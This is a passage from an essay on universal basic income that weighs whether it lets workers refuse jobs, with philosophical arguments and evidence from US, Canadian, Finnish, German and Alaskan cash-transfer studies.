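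The effect on saving also depends on what the payment replaces. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs* (Luduvice, 2021) modelled a reform that abolished American income support and divided the same money equally among everyone. Total capital grew because poor people could no longer count on extra help in bad times and had to save more. Paying everyone $1,000 a month instead required much higher consumption taxes, and capital fell, as it did in Chang and colleagues' model. None of these models has the state investing part of the revenue. Wossnig's simulation lets the state accumulate capital, but an income tax that paid for a basic income still barely reduced the concentration of wealth.

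### A permanent payment to everyone

The American and German trials told recipients that the money would stop after three years. Someone who expects her income to fall has good reason to save, so a permanent payment might lead to less saving than the German trial found. It might also lead to more investment, as in Kenya, because people could commit to a business or a mortgage. Bartik and colleagues suggest that governments that want to increase wealth should consider more permanent payments.

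The closest evidence on long-lasting payments in a rich country probably comes from Massachusetts, where the state lottery paid large prizes in yearly instalments over 20 years. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) surveyed players who had won in the 1980s. After receiving about half of their prize money, winners had saved around 16% of it. That is well above the American trial's result but less than half the German rate. A person who saved 16% of the $12,000 guarantee would invest $1,920 a year and, at a 5% annual return, have about $63,000 after 20 years.

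A trial with a thousand recipients is also too small to affect share prices. If a government paid every American adult $12,000 a year and they all invested a third of it, they would put about $1.1 trillion a year into shares and other assets, or 0.6% of American households' present net worth. They could acquire existing shares only if the present owners sold, and their purchases might drive up the price. Land prices seem to have risen in a similar way in the Kenyan villages. Households said their land had gained more in value than the total cash they had received, although they had bought no more land. Some of the increase came from new buildings, but much of it probably reflected a belief that others would now pay more. This benefited existing landowners and made land more expensive for anyone who wanted to buy it.

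Funding the payment with a wealth tax could reduce this problem. If owners of capital had to sell shares to pay the tax, recipients could buy those shares without driving up the price. A tax on wages would not make owners sell, and it would take money from workers who might otherwise have saved it. The trials could not measure the effect of either tax, because donors funded them and nobody's taxes went up.

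Recipients in all three trials could also expect to support themselves by working after the payments ended. If wages disappeared, they would have a much stronger reason to buy shares but less money to buy them with. Those who shared Imas's fear that a new government might stop the payments would try to build up capital, while those who trusted the payments to continue could reasonably spend everything they received.

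## Judging the argument that the payment frees people from having to take a job

A person who spends every payment and never buys a share may still gain one advantage that owners of capital have: she may be able to turn down a job. This is the exit option, the ability to refuse or leave a job without falling into poverty. The argument that a basic income provides it has four steps:

1. People who own no property have to work for someone who does, because they have no other way to live.
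2. A person does not agree to a job quite freely if she cannot afford to refuse it.
3. An income that covers her living costs, and does not depend on working, lets her live without the job.
4. The income therefore gives her the power to refuse.

### What makes a worker unfree

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended the first two steps in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*. He points out that the law entitles everyone to work for no one, but that few people have the power to use this right: "Some can live without subordinating themselves, but most cannot."

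One reply is that workers can escape employment by saving up and opening a shop, as some do. Cohen answered this in a 1983 essay, *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom*, with the example of ten people in a locked room whose only key will let just one of them out. Each is free to leave as long as nobody else does, but as a group they are trapped. Similarly, an economy has customers for only so many small shops.

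A basic income would let many more people leave their jobs, but while most income comes from labour, it has a similar limit because the tax raises less when people stop working. Suppose 100 workers earn $30,000 each and a 40% tax funds a payment of $12,000 to everyone. If 20 of them stop working, the same tax funds only $9,600 each. If the income came from machines instead, people could stop working without shrinking the payment.

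The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs has a broader idea of freedom. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995) he argues that a person is really free only if she has both the right and the means to do what she might want to do. She could use those means to refuse a bad employer, but also to study, care for a parent or surf. A work test would rule out some of these uses. *Justifying Basic Income* (1996) explains that he wants the payment to be the highest that a society can sustain, and the same for everyone regardless of where or with whom they live.

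In an earlier, Marxist version of the idea, van der Veen and Van Parijs (1986) argued in *A Capitalist Road to Communism* that a society could reach communism without passing through socialism. They defined socialism as collective ownership by workers, with rewards according to labour, and communism as a society in which everyone's basic needs are met and nobody's share depends on how much she works. The government could bring this about by raising a basic income as technology reduced the need for labour, while private owners kept the machines. With an average income of $30,000 and a 90% tax, someone without a job would receive $27,000 and an average earner would end up with $30,000, so paid work would make little difference to what people could buy.

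In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), the American philosopher Karl Widerquist argues that poor people lack independence because the law keeps them off land and resources from which they could otherwise make a living. He concludes that people who benefit from those property rules owe the poor enough to live on without serving an owner. He calls this freedom the power to say no. On his account, a plot of land or a portfolio of shares would work as well as a basic income if it was large enough to live on.

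In *Basic Income as a Socialist Project*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright gives three reasons why a generous payment would strengthen workers' bargaining position. If some people leave the labour market, employers have to compete harder for those who remain. Unions also bargain better when workers are scarce. And the payment is an "inexhaustible strike fund", because workers keep receiving it however long a strike lasts. If 1,000 workers strike for three months, a guarantee of $1,000 a month gives them $3 million that their union does not have to provide. But Wright simply assumes that the payment is enough for a modest life and that people would keep working and investing enough to fund it.

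### How large the guarantee has to be

The $12,000 guarantee would let some people do without a job but not others, because people who share a home can live more cheaply. The table compares the guarantee with the 2025 US federal poverty guidelines.

| Adults sharing a home | Combined guarantee | Poverty guideline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $15,650 | −$3,650 |
| 2 | $24,000 | $21,150 | +$2,850 |
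| 3 | $36,000 | $26,650 | +$9,350 |

Van Parijs (Boston Review, 2000) defined a basic income as a payment to each adult. Under that definition, a lone parent with two children would receive $12,000, compared with $36,000 if each child counted in full. Unless the government also paid child benefits, the lone parent would be among the people least able to leave a bad job.

Being able to survive without a job is also not quite the same as being able to refuse one. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, model a person who needs an amount c₀ to survive, can earn at most w, and has an income T from other sources. If T and w together are less than c₀, she dies. If T alone is less than c₀ but her wage can make up the difference, she works out of need. Once T exceeds c₀ she works only by choice, and only if her wage is higher than

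v′(1) / u′(T − c₀),

where v′(1) is the value to her of the first bit of free time she gives up and u′(T − c₀) is the value of another dollar. Just above subsistence another dollar is extremely valuable, so she will take almost any job, although she could survive without one.

Suppose survival costs $10,000, and an extra dollar becomes half as valuable to a worker each time the amount she has left after covering that cost doubles. A guarantee of $12,000 leaves her $2,000, and one of $24,000 leaves her $14,000. Doubling the guarantee therefore makes the lowest wage she will accept seven times as high. A government that wants people to be able to refuse bad jobs has to pay well above subsistence.

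A payment too small to live on still gives people time to look for a better job and reduces how much they have to work. Someone who spends $20,000 a year and has $4,000 saved can search without working for about ten weeks. With the $12,000 guarantee, she can search for six months. If a full-time job pays $40,000, she needs to work half of full-time hours to cover her spending. With the guarantee and a 40% tax on her wages, she needs to work only a third. For most people in work, this would be the main benefit.

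Korinek and Juelfs suggest starting with a modest basic income and linking it to the part of national income that does not come from labour, so that the payment would grow fastest when automation was advancing fastest. If that income grew by 5% a year per person, a payment of $3,000 would take about 28 years to reach $12,000. Someone who lost her job in the first few years would therefore wait more than two decades for a payment that size.

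### Whether the payment would subsidize low wages

Employers might respond to a basic income by paying less, since their workers could live on lower wages. People who warn of this usually cite the English parish of Speenhamland, where magistrates decided in 1795 to top up poor labourers' wages in line with the price of bread. A labourer lost nothing from a wage cut if the parish made up the whole difference. A royal commission concluded in 1834 that such top-ups had led farmers to cut wages, though later historians have doubted its evidence.

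Under a basic income or a negative income tax with a 40% tax or phase-out rate, a worker whose pay falls by $1,000 is $600 worse off, so she still has good reason to resist a cut. She can also leave the job without losing the guarantee.

A payment that depends on having a job is more likely to lower wages than one that doesn't, because it draws more people into work. The economist Jesse Rothstein compared the two in a simulation published in 2010. A dollar spent on the earned income tax credit, which goes only to people who work, raised after-tax incomes by 73 cents, because employers kept part of it by paying lower wages. A dollar spent on a negative income tax raised them by $1.39, because some people worked less and employers had to pay the others more.

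Korinek and Juelfs prove a similar result. When people receive more income from sources other than work, they offer less labour and the market wage rises. Employers also have to offer better conditions, since people with more money care more about how pleasant a job is. Cutting benefits has the reverse effect, which may partly explain why such cuts appeal to owners of capital. They assume that the extra income comes from additional output at nobody's expense and that the number of machines stays fixed, so a tax-funded payment could have a smaller effect on take-home pay.

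A payment below subsistence can enable people to take jobs that pay too little to live on. If survival costs $10,000, nobody can live on a job that pays $7,000. With a payment of $4,000, a person could live on that job but could not live without one. Some of these jobs would be worth having, such as an apprenticeship or part-time work in a theatre. Van Parijs sees this as an advantage, and his survey article *Basic Income* presents the payment as a strategy against unemployment as well as poverty. But an employer could also use the payment to fill a job that is badly paid and unpleasant. Keeping the minimum wage would limit this while the payment was low.

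Machines also set an upper limit on wages. If a robot can clean an office for $18 an hour, a basic income may help cleaners raise their pay from $15 to nearly $18. Above $18, the employer will buy the robot. The trials are the place to look for evidence of how much hours and wages actually changed when people received payments.

### Whether people who could work should have to

Many people think it is unfair for someone who could work to live off those who do. The American philosopher John Rawls wrote in 1988 that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves. He suggested counting leisure as part of what a person has. Someone who chooses not to work has a whole working day of extra leisure, which Rawls treated as equal to what the worst-off full-time workers receive. In his view, the surfer therefore already has a fair share and cannot also claim public money.

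Stuart White bases his objection on reciprocity. He argues that people who willingly share in what others produce should make a reasonable contribution in return if they can, and that those who do not are exploiting the people who work. He applies this duty only where society gives everyone a fair chance to contribute and a decent reward for it, and he counts care for children or relatives as a contribution. His principle therefore requires much less of a poor worker in an unfair economy than most work tests do.

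Van Parijs replied to Rawls in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991), reprinted in Widerquist's anthology *Basic Income* (2013). He argues that getting a good job is partly luck, like receiving an inheritance. Employers often pay more than they need to, because well-paid staff work harder and stay longer. As a result, more people want jobs than can get them, and those who get one receive a rent, meaning pay above what they would have accepted.

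Suppose ten people want eight jobs that pay $50,000, and each of them would do the work for $30,000. Each job then carries a rent of $20,000, or $160,000 in total. If everyone has an equal claim to the jobs, each person's share of the rent is $16,000. The government could collect $20,000 from each job holder and pay all ten people $16,000. Each worker would end up with $46,000, and each person without a job would have $16,000.

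Giving each person a tradable right to eight-tenths of a job would have the same result. The two who did not want to work would sell their rights for $16,000 each, and the other eight would each pay $4,000 for the two-tenths they lacked. Loek Groot works out this equivalence in *Basic income, unemployment and job scarcity*. He regards the income tax as the price workers pay for holding a scarce job.

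This is a good answer for people who want work and cannot find it, but it is less convincing for the surfer. If an eleventh person who doesn't want a job joins the group, everyone's share falls from $16,000 to about $14,500. David Piachaud, a social policy professor at the London School of Economics, objects that Van Parijs ignores the difference between voluntary and involuntary unemployment, according to a reply on the website of BIEN, the Basic Income Earth Network. Van Parijs could answer that a daughter may inherit a house and sell it without wanting to live there. But that assumes the jobs belong to everyone, which his critics deny.

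Van Parijs also relies on other people's willingness to work. Simon Birnbaum, in *Should surfers be ostracized?* (2011), examines how Van Parijs defends the surfer's choice while supporting a strong public work ethic, which would lead people to work more and so raise tax revenue and the basic income. But a society where people shame surfers for not working is hardly neutral between ways of life.

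Groot argues that a shortage of jobs justifies a higher basic income. In the example, though, if only two of the eight jobs remained and each still carried a rent of $20,000, everyone's share would be just $4,000. Job rents cannot fund the payment in an economy with very few jobs. Van Parijs would then have to rely on his other argument, in *Basic Income and Social Democracy*, that most income is a gift from nature and the past, so everyone has an equal claim to it. Santens makes a similar argument.

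Automation greatly weakens the reciprocity objection. A surfer who lives on the income from machines takes little or nothing from other people's labour. Owners who do not work live on the same income, so a duty to contribute would apply to them too. They could reply that they own the machines, but that is a claim about property, and it would be just as strong against sharing the income with someone who works.

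### Leaving a job and having a say in it

In *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work*, the American political theorist Alex Gourevitch argues that being able to leave a job does not make a worker free while she stays in it. He draws on nineteenth-century American labour activists who wanted workers to control productive assets and run their own workplaces. These activists sought to change work itself, whereas a basic income only offers a way out of it.

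Managers have power partly because their workers cannot afford to leave, and partly because the law lets them decide whom to hire, what to produce and when to close a plant. A basic income makes it easier to leave but does not change managers' legal powers. Suppose a warehouse company switches its staff to night shifts. A packer with a basic income can quit, and the company may reconsider if enough others do the same, but she still has no vote on the shifts.

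People who quit can also lose more than their wages. A nurse may love her work and have close friends on her ward. Korinek and Juelfs measure the total loss by the income a person would need to be just as well off without the job. This is less than her wages for someone who dislikes her work, but it may be more for the nurse, and for some people no sum would be enough. If the nurse earns $40,000 and would need $50,000 to give up her job, a $12,000 guarantee gives her little protection against a bad manager. She may be able to move to another hospital, which matters more to her than being able to live without work.

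Gourevitch also fears that individual payments could lead people to rely on their own bargaining power instead of organizing. He and Lucas Stanczyk argue that a basic income high enough to threaten employers could pass only if workers were already powerful. *Does Basic Income Assume a Can Opener?* (2018) summarizes their charge with a joke about an economist stranded with a tin of beans who proposes to assume a can opener. The essay welcomes the criticism but disputes central parts of it.

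Wright and Widerquist have the better argument about what the payment would do once it existed. Unions protect people from poverty, but they also bargain over safety, dismissals and new technology, so workers with a basic income would still have reasons to join one. In *The Voluntary-Participation Ideal*, Widerquist writes that the payment would greatly strengthen workers' power to unionize and strike. Gourevitch and Stanczyk are more convincing about how a country would come to adopt such a payment. A small payment may become law without a strong labour movement, but it would not let many people strike for long.

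Spreading capital ownership would not automatically give the packer a say in her warehouse either. Shares in her employer, as under Kelso's plan, could give her more of a say than a tiny stake in every large company, if they carried votes. Alan Thomas argues in *Full Employment and UBI* that Rawls preferred having the state act as employer of last resort to paying a basic income, because he cared about the power that comes with owning capital as well as about income.

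In *Post-Work Socialism* (2022), Gourevitch proposes that people share whatever work remains necessary under democratic planning. If machines reduced that work to 400 hours a week in a town of 100 adults, each would do four hours. This would meet White's demand for reciprocity, but nobody could refuse all work without breaking the arrangement. Sharing the work could also waste people's time. If a trained engineer can do in one hour a job that takes an untrained neighbour ten, the town loses nine hours of leisure each time the neighbour does the job.

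### When employers need few people

Being able to quit gives a worker the most bargaining power when she is expensive to replace. Suppose she produces $60,000 a year, earns $45,000, and could be replaced by a machine that does the same work for $50,000. She may be able to raise her pay to almost $50,000 by threatening to leave. If the machine's cost falls to $10,000, the employer will pay her no more than that. The $12,000 guarantee lets her refuse the job, but refusing will not raise the offer.

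The guarantee would then protect her from bad jobs without helping her get a good one. This weakens Wright's version of the argument, which depends on employers wanting labour. It matters less for Widerquist's, because she can have the power to say no even if no employer offers her more.

A few workers might keep some bargaining power. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which a person still has to switch the machines on every morning. The job pays badly because almost anyone could do it. If 1,000 people could press the switch, one of them would gain nothing by refusing, but all of them together could stop production, and a basic income would help them hold out. The owners would then have an equally strong reason to automate the switch.

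People who no longer depend on employers may come to depend on the state instead. A dismissed worker can apply to other companies, but no one else would replace a basic income that the government stopped. The US Congress used this kind of power in labour disputes in 1981, when it barred households from becoming eligible for food stamps while a member was on strike. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1988. If a basic income had a similar rule, workers could not use it as a strike fund.

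The philosopher Philip Pettit, who defends a republican right to a basic income, holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if he never does. By this standard, a payment that officials can stop at will does not make her free. The payment would have to be a legal right that courts enforce and officials cannot attach conditions to. Even then, as the comparison with oil states showed, people whose work nobody needs may have trouble defending that right.

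Van der Veen and Groot (2024), in *Revisiting the capitalist road to communism*, update the 1986 proposal by applying it to an economy with two kinds of capital, one that complements labour and one that can fully replace it. In their basic simulation, the economy can afford a basic income that rises with automation. Whether the change is politically possible depends on who has power over the technology. It becomes possible to some extent in some scenarios, including ones with market-socialist reforms. The most promising scenario has labour and automation capital becoming more productive at similar rates. They also find that communism, in the 1986 sense, does not require the end of human labour.

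That result is encouraging for the exit option, which would be strongest in an economy where machines produced enough to fund a comfortable guarantee while employers still wanted workers. Such a period might be short, and a government that waited for wages to collapse before introducing the guarantee would miss it.

### Paying people to work

Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, would rather pay people to work than give everyone a large basic income. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he expects that a large basic income would be only a limited help to societies as powerful AI arrives. He calls this an intuition and says the full effects may be impossible to know until someone tries it. He suggests large negative tax rates on earnings. At a rate of −200%, someone who earned $5,000 from teaching music would receive another $10,000 from the government.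 The subsidy could support work that people find meaningful but that pays little or nothing today. With public investment, it could also support new work that uses distinctively human talents, perhaps in fields such as space development.

Without a separate guarantee, a subsidy tied to earnings would bring back the compulsion that a basic income is supposed to remove. A person with no earnings would get no subsidy, so she would have to find somebody to pay her. The government would also have to check that the work was real. Otherwise two friends could pay each other $5,000 for music lessons that never took place and collect $10,000 each. Officials who decided which activities counted would gain considerable control over how people spent their time.

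Korinek and Juelfs reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They ask how a planner who cared equally about everyone's welfare would divide up work as machines improved. The planner would give everyone the same income and let the least productive people stop working first, because they give up as much leisure to work as anyone else but produce less. Work requirements on welfare do the reverse, since they apply mainly to people with low wages. No real government could follow the planner's rule exactly, because productive people would have an incentive to hide their abilities.

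Korinek and Juelfs accept two reasons to encourage people to work more than they would choose to. Work may benefit others, for example by creating social ties or political stability, and it may benefit the worker in ways she overlooks, such as giving structure to her days. The best subsidy, in their view, equals the combined monetary value of these benefits. If an hour in a community kitchen is worth $3 to other people and brings the volunteer $2 in benefits she overlooks, the subsidy should be $5. If the work makes traffic worse or takes her away from her family more than she realizes, the government should pay less and might even tax the work.

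Korinek and Juelfs cite research finding that losing a job harms people's health, family life and children's education. But retirement on average makes people happier, so much of the harm seems to come from what unemployment means in a society that expects adults to work. They also cite a Gallup survey in which nearly 85% of employees worldwide were not engaged in their work. Employees who are not engaged may still value their colleagues and routine, so the survey does not show that most people would be better off without their jobs.

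Other proposals would require public service in return for a basic income, or make companies hire a certain number of people for every million dollars of profit. Korinek and Juelfs object that people disagree about which work is good for society, and that there may be better ways to provide the benefits of work, such as a sports club where a town's residents can meet. Korinek and Juelfs would support jobs for people who want them during the transition, but expect an unconditional income to be best in the long run.

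Their reasoning justifies a bonus for useful work, but not withholding the guarantee from people who do none, because how much an hour in the kitchen helps other people doesn't affect how much the volunteer needs to live on. A government could therefore combine Weinzierl's subsidy with a basic income, although each dollar spent on the subsidy would leave less for the guarantee. With a $12,000 guarantee and a subsidy of $5 an hour, someone who spent 20 hours a week in the kitchen would receive $17,200 a year, and someone who spent those hours surfing would receive $12,000.

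## Measuring how payments change work

If a payment makes people less dependent on employers, they should turn down more bad offers, search longer when out of work, and end up with better conditions or higher pay. A fall in working hours is weaker evidence of reduced dependence, because someone who likes her job and could always have left it may also work less once she has more money. Even so, most researchers have concentrated on hours and earnings, which are easier to measure and largely determine what a scheme costs.

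In *Basic Income and the Labour Market*, Green (2023) separates the question of how a basic income changes people's decisions to work from the question of whether it could serve as a backstop that lets them demand better conditions and wages. Theory doesn't settle the answer, since in the job-search models of Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) a basic income can raise or lower employment and can shift the gains from a job towards the worker or the employer. A worker in a stronger position may ask for regular shifts instead of more money, so a study that measured only wages could miss the improvement.

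### Four American experiments with a negative income tax

Between 1968 and 1982, the US government tested a negative income tax on families in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle and Denver. The Seattle-Denver experiment was the largest, with 4,800 families, and the most generous. Its guarantee averaged about 115% of the poverty line, and payments fell by roughly 50 cents for each dollar a family earned.

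The economist Gary Burtless compiled the results in *The Work Response* (1986). The table shows the change in yearly hours worked relative to families who could not receive the payments.

| Experiment | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | −1% | −25% | – |
| Rural | −3% | −28% | – |
| Gary | −7% | +5% | −30% |
| Seattle-Denver | −9% | −18% | −14% |
| Weighted average | −7% | −17% | −17% |

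The percentage cuts in women's working hours are large partly because many women worked few hours to begin with. A 1981 review by the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the average cut at 2 hours a week for husbands, who worked 33, and 2.5 hours for wives, who worked 12.5.

In the Gary and Seattle-Denver experiments, people who stayed in work barely reduced their weekly hours. Total hours fell mostly because periods of employment were shorter and periods without a job were longer. People may have gone longer without a job because they were holding out for better offers or because they were taking time off, and data on hours alone are not enough to tell which.

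Part of the measured reduction came from families underreporting their earnings. Families in the payment group received larger payments if they reported lower earnings, while the comparison families had no such reason to hide income. When researchers checked the reports against employers' records in the unemployment insurance system, the whole fall in earnings in Gary disappeared. In Seattle and Denver, the fall in wives' earnings virtually disappeared, but most of the fall among husbands and single mothers remained.

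### A whole town in Manitoba

From 1975 to 1977, the Mincome experiment offered a negative income tax to everyone in Dauphin, a Canadian town of just under 9,000 people. A family of four with no other income received the equivalent of C$19,500 a year in 2014 prices, about half the median household income. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar a family earned. About a fifth of the residents took part at some point.

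*Basic Income in a Small Town* (Calnitsky and Latner, 2017) measured the share of households with any wages in a given month. That share fell by 11.3 percentage points more in Dauphin than among similar households elsewhere in Manitoba that received no payments. Among households that received the same payments but whose neighbours did not, the relative fall was 8.2 points. Calnitsky and Latner attribute the other 3.1 points to living in a town where everyone had the same choice, which may have reduced the stigma of leaving work.

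These estimates rest on 147 households in Dauphin, 100 in the comparison group and 45 in the scattered group, and the 3.1 points could easily be due to chance. The head was over 50 in 39% of the Dauphin households, against 13% of the comparison group, so more people in the Dauphin households would have been retiring anyway. Retirement cannot explain the fall of 18.6 points among young households, though under-reporting may explain part of it, since the wage figures came from the office that calculated the payments. In Winnipeg, where Mincome chose recipients at random, hours fell by only 1% for men, 3% for married women and 4% for unmarried women.

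Of 322 Dauphin participants who explained why they had joined, 35 gave a reason that suggested working less. Twelve could not find work, eight were ill, disabled or old, eight wanted to care for family, and seven were going to school. One 31-year-old woman wanted to "spend a year at home with my children". Nobody said they wanted more leisure, though few people would have told the programme's staff that. The payment supported the twelve who could not find work, but they had no job to refuse or leave.

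Dauphin's employers provide better evidence on bargaining power. Mincome sent a questionnaire to every business in Dauphin and seven other towns before the payments began, and again about nine months into the programme. The answers lay unanalysed in an archive until Calnitsky (2016) digitized them in *When Poverty Disappears*.

| | Dauphin | Other towns |
|---|---|---|
| Median pay offered for vacancies | +22% | No change |
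| Median pay of new staff | +18% | +12% |
| Employers who received job applications | 54%, then 42% | About 55% both times |
| Employers who had hired nobody in four months | 56%, then 73% | 63%, then 61% |

Employers received fewer applications, hired less and offered more money, as Wright's argument about bargaining power predicts. One owner with a staff of 40 complained that applicants were "not willing to train at reduced salary". Supporters of the exit option hope for this kind of refusal, which is also evidence against the fear that employers would use the payment to cut wages.

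But fewer than one in five businesses returned a usable form, and only those with vacancies or new staff could answer the questions about pay. The other towns' figures also look unreliable, because pay for new staff rose by 12% while the pay offered for vacancies did not change, despite high inflation. If the 12% rise is a better guide to the trend, the gain in Dauphin was nearer 6% than 22%.

### Longer searches but no better jobs

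The OpenResearch trial collected far more detail on job search and working conditions. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that $1,000 a month reduced the share of recipients with a job by 3.9 percentage points and recipients' working hours by about 1.4 a week. Excluding the payments, their yearly income was about $1,800 lower than the comparison group's. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. The reduction in work came mainly from people who had given up their main job or not yet taken one, rather than from people who dropped a second job.

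Recipients searched longer, going without work for an average of 8.6 months at a time, versus 7.8 in the comparison group. They were more likely to look for a job, but applied for about 0.8 fewer positions over three months than the comparison group's 5.5. More of them said they would insist on interesting work or flexible hours, though these last two differences may be chance, given how many questions the researchers asked. The lowest wage they would accept did not change.

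The longer search did not lead to better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues combined 35 measures of job quality, including training, irregular shifts, discrimination and satisfaction with pay, and could rule out even a small overall improvement. Recipients earned 11 cents less per hour, and the results rule out an increase of more than 60 cents. Economists who forecast the results had expected pay to rise. Recipients spent most of the hours they gained on leisure, and their time on child care did not measurably increase.

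This is strong evidence that three years of payments did not help individuals find better jobs among those already on offer. It is much weaker evidence about whether employers would improve their offers if everyone could refuse them. The trial spread its recipients over 19 counties, so an employer who lost one applicant could hire someone without the payment.

The German pilot had a similar limitation and showed even less change. Bernhard and colleagues detected no effect of €1,200 a month on employment or on how often people changed jobs. They saw a slight rise in training and a small shift to part-time work that may have been chance. With only 107 recipients, the trial could easily have missed a fall in employment as large as the one in the American trial. The German recipients also started out better off, so they probably depended less on their employers than the Americans did.

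Dozens of smaller American pilots have also reported results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, covers 30 randomized pilots that published results on employment. On average, the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points. But in the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, which together had more than half of all recipients, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points. The larger pilots deserve more weight, because many of the small ones lost touch with a large share of their participants, and those who kept answering surveys may be the ones doing well.

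### Finland's unconditional benefit

Finland tested something different, because its recipients were already living on unemployment benefits. In 2017 and 2018, the government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people aged 25 to 58 €560 a month, about the same as their existing benefit after tax. Recipients did not have to look for work to get it, and they kept all of it if they found a job.

People without work were therefore hardly better off than before, but those who took a job gained much more from it. If people had stayed unemployed mainly because work did not pay, employment should have risen sharply. Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen found in *Removing Welfare Traps* (2022) that employment did not change significantly in the first year. In the second year, recipients worked 78 days on average, six more than the comparison group. The government had meanwhile tightened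 the rules for other unemployed people, which makes the difference hard to interpret.

The result also counts against the fear that people stop looking for work once they no longer have to. But it is a limited test of the exit option, because few people can live on €560 a month in Finland, and many recipients still claimed other benefits that required them to seek work.

### Alaska's dividend and lottery prizes

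Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had followed a similar path before the dividend. They found no effect on the share of people employed, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%.

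Jones and Marinescu think the dividend led some people to work less, but that spending it created jobs for others. They found signs that employment did worse in industries that sell outside Alaska, which gain little from residents' spending, than in local services. Their comparison depends on how well the other states represent Alaska without the dividend. The payment is also too small for anyone to quit for long, so the study is more informative about the effects of spending than about whether people would refuse work.

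Lottery prizes are often large enough to live on. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote surveyed Massachusetts winners and found that they earned about 11 cents less for each dollar of their yearly instalments. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues, using American tax records, found a drop of about 50 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income. Much of the gap may come from how researchers spread a prize over the winner's life. Suppose a woman wins $100,000 and then earns $2,000 less a year. She gives up 50 cents of earnings per prize dollar spent if she spends $4,000 of the prize each year, but only 10 cents if she spends $20,000. Most lottery studies have to assume how fast winners spend. Vivalt and colleagues say their trial's results agree fairly well with the lottery studies if recipients treated each payment as money for that month.

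### Why the results differ

The better American studies agree quite closely once their results are adjusted for the size of the payment. The four large pilots imply that a 10% rise in income lowers employment by about 1.8%, and the OpenResearch trial implies about 1.6%. Burtless's averages from the 1970s imply that the same rise lowers hours by 1.1% for husbands and wives and by 1.8% for single mothers. At the first two rates, a payment that raised incomes by 40% would reduce employment by 6 or 7%.

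The Seattle and Denver payments also reduced the reward for work because they shrank as earnings rose. A man who gave up $10,000 of earnings there got about $5,000 of it back through a larger payment, while in the OpenResearch trial he would have got nothing back. Time off therefore cost about half as much in Seattle and Denver, which is one reason to expect a larger response there. The payments in Germany and Alaska and the lottery prizes, like the OpenResearch payments, left the reward for work unchanged, while Finland's increased it.

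The length of the payments also affects the measured response. In Seattle and Denver, some families were promised payments for three years and others for five. At the peak of the effect, husbands with the five-year promise worked 13% fewer hours, wives 27% and single mothers 32%. Burtless reports that single mothers took about four and a half years to reach 90% of their full response, so a three-year trial is too short to observe it. He also notes that a temporary scheme with a steep phase-out could instead overstate the response, because people lose less income by taking time off while the scheme lasts and may do so before it ends.

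The effects can outlast the payments. Price and Song (2017), in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, followed the Seattle and Denver families through official records for four decades. After the experiment ended, adults who had received payments earned about $1,800 a year less than those who had not. Most of the difference arose between the ages of 50 and 60, which suggests earlier retirement.

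Paying a whole community can have indirect effects that raise or lower employment. In Dauphin, neighbours' choices may have made it easier to leave work, while in Alaska extra spending seems to have created jobs. Higher wages could also draw some people back to work. A trial with scattered recipients misses these effects, so multiplying its results by the population could overstate or understate how a national scheme would change work.

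### Whether fewer hours are a cost

In Seattle and Denver, two-parent families received about $2,700 a year more in payments than comparison families did from existing programmes, but they earned nearly $1,800 less, so their incomes were only about $900 higher. Burtless doubted that most taxpayers would spend $3 to raise poor families' incomes by $1.

His sum gives no value to the families' extra time. Vivalt and colleagues observe that their recipients' choices showed how much they value time away from work. Some of the researchers who evaluated the German pilot go further in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), which makes individual autonomy central to judging how a basic income affects recipients' welfare. On this view, a scheme that let a tired parent leave a night shift has succeeded, even though the statistics record a lost job.

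The two sides can agree on part of the calculation. When a woman gives up $5,000 of wages, she bears most of the loss herself and presumably thinks the time is worth it. Other people lose the tax she would have paid and pay for any increase in her benefits. In Germany, Bernhard and colleagues estimate the lost revenue at about 7.5% of the payment, or €90 a month for each recipient, although the shift to part-time work behind this estimate may be due to chance. In Seattle and Denver, the cost to others was much larger because a family's payment rose by 50 cents for each dollar of wages it lost.

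None of this shows whether people were under less compulsion. To find out, researchers would need to record which job offers recipients refused and why, and what the jobs they left were like. They would also need employers' pay records from a place where everyone received the payment. Suppose two towns each lose 5% of their working hours. In one, people leave good and bad jobs equally and employers replace them at the same pay, so recipients have mainly gained free time. In the other, a warehouse loses night staff and has to raise night-shift pay from $15 to $17 an hour. The workers who left have gained bargaining power, and those who stay on the night shift benefit too.

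By this test, the OpenResearch results point towards free time and the Dauphin survey towards bargaining power. The OpenResearch data are far better, but only the Dauphin experiment gave employers a reason to change their offers.

### Taxes and machines

No trial funded its payments by taxing the people it studied. The money came from donors or governments, or in Alaska from oil. Under the $12,000 guarantee and 40% tax, someone at the break-even income of $30,000 would keep 60 cents of each extra dollar. In Burtless's averages, a 10% cut in take-home hourly pay, with income held constant, lowers husbands' hours by about 0.9% and wives' by about 1.8%. As a rough estimate, a 40% cut would therefore lower hours by about 4% for husbands and 7% for wives at the break-even income, where people gain nothing from the scheme. People with higher incomes would lose money overall, which might lead some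 of them to work more. Taxpayers would also have less to spend, so fewer new jobs would appear than in Alaska.

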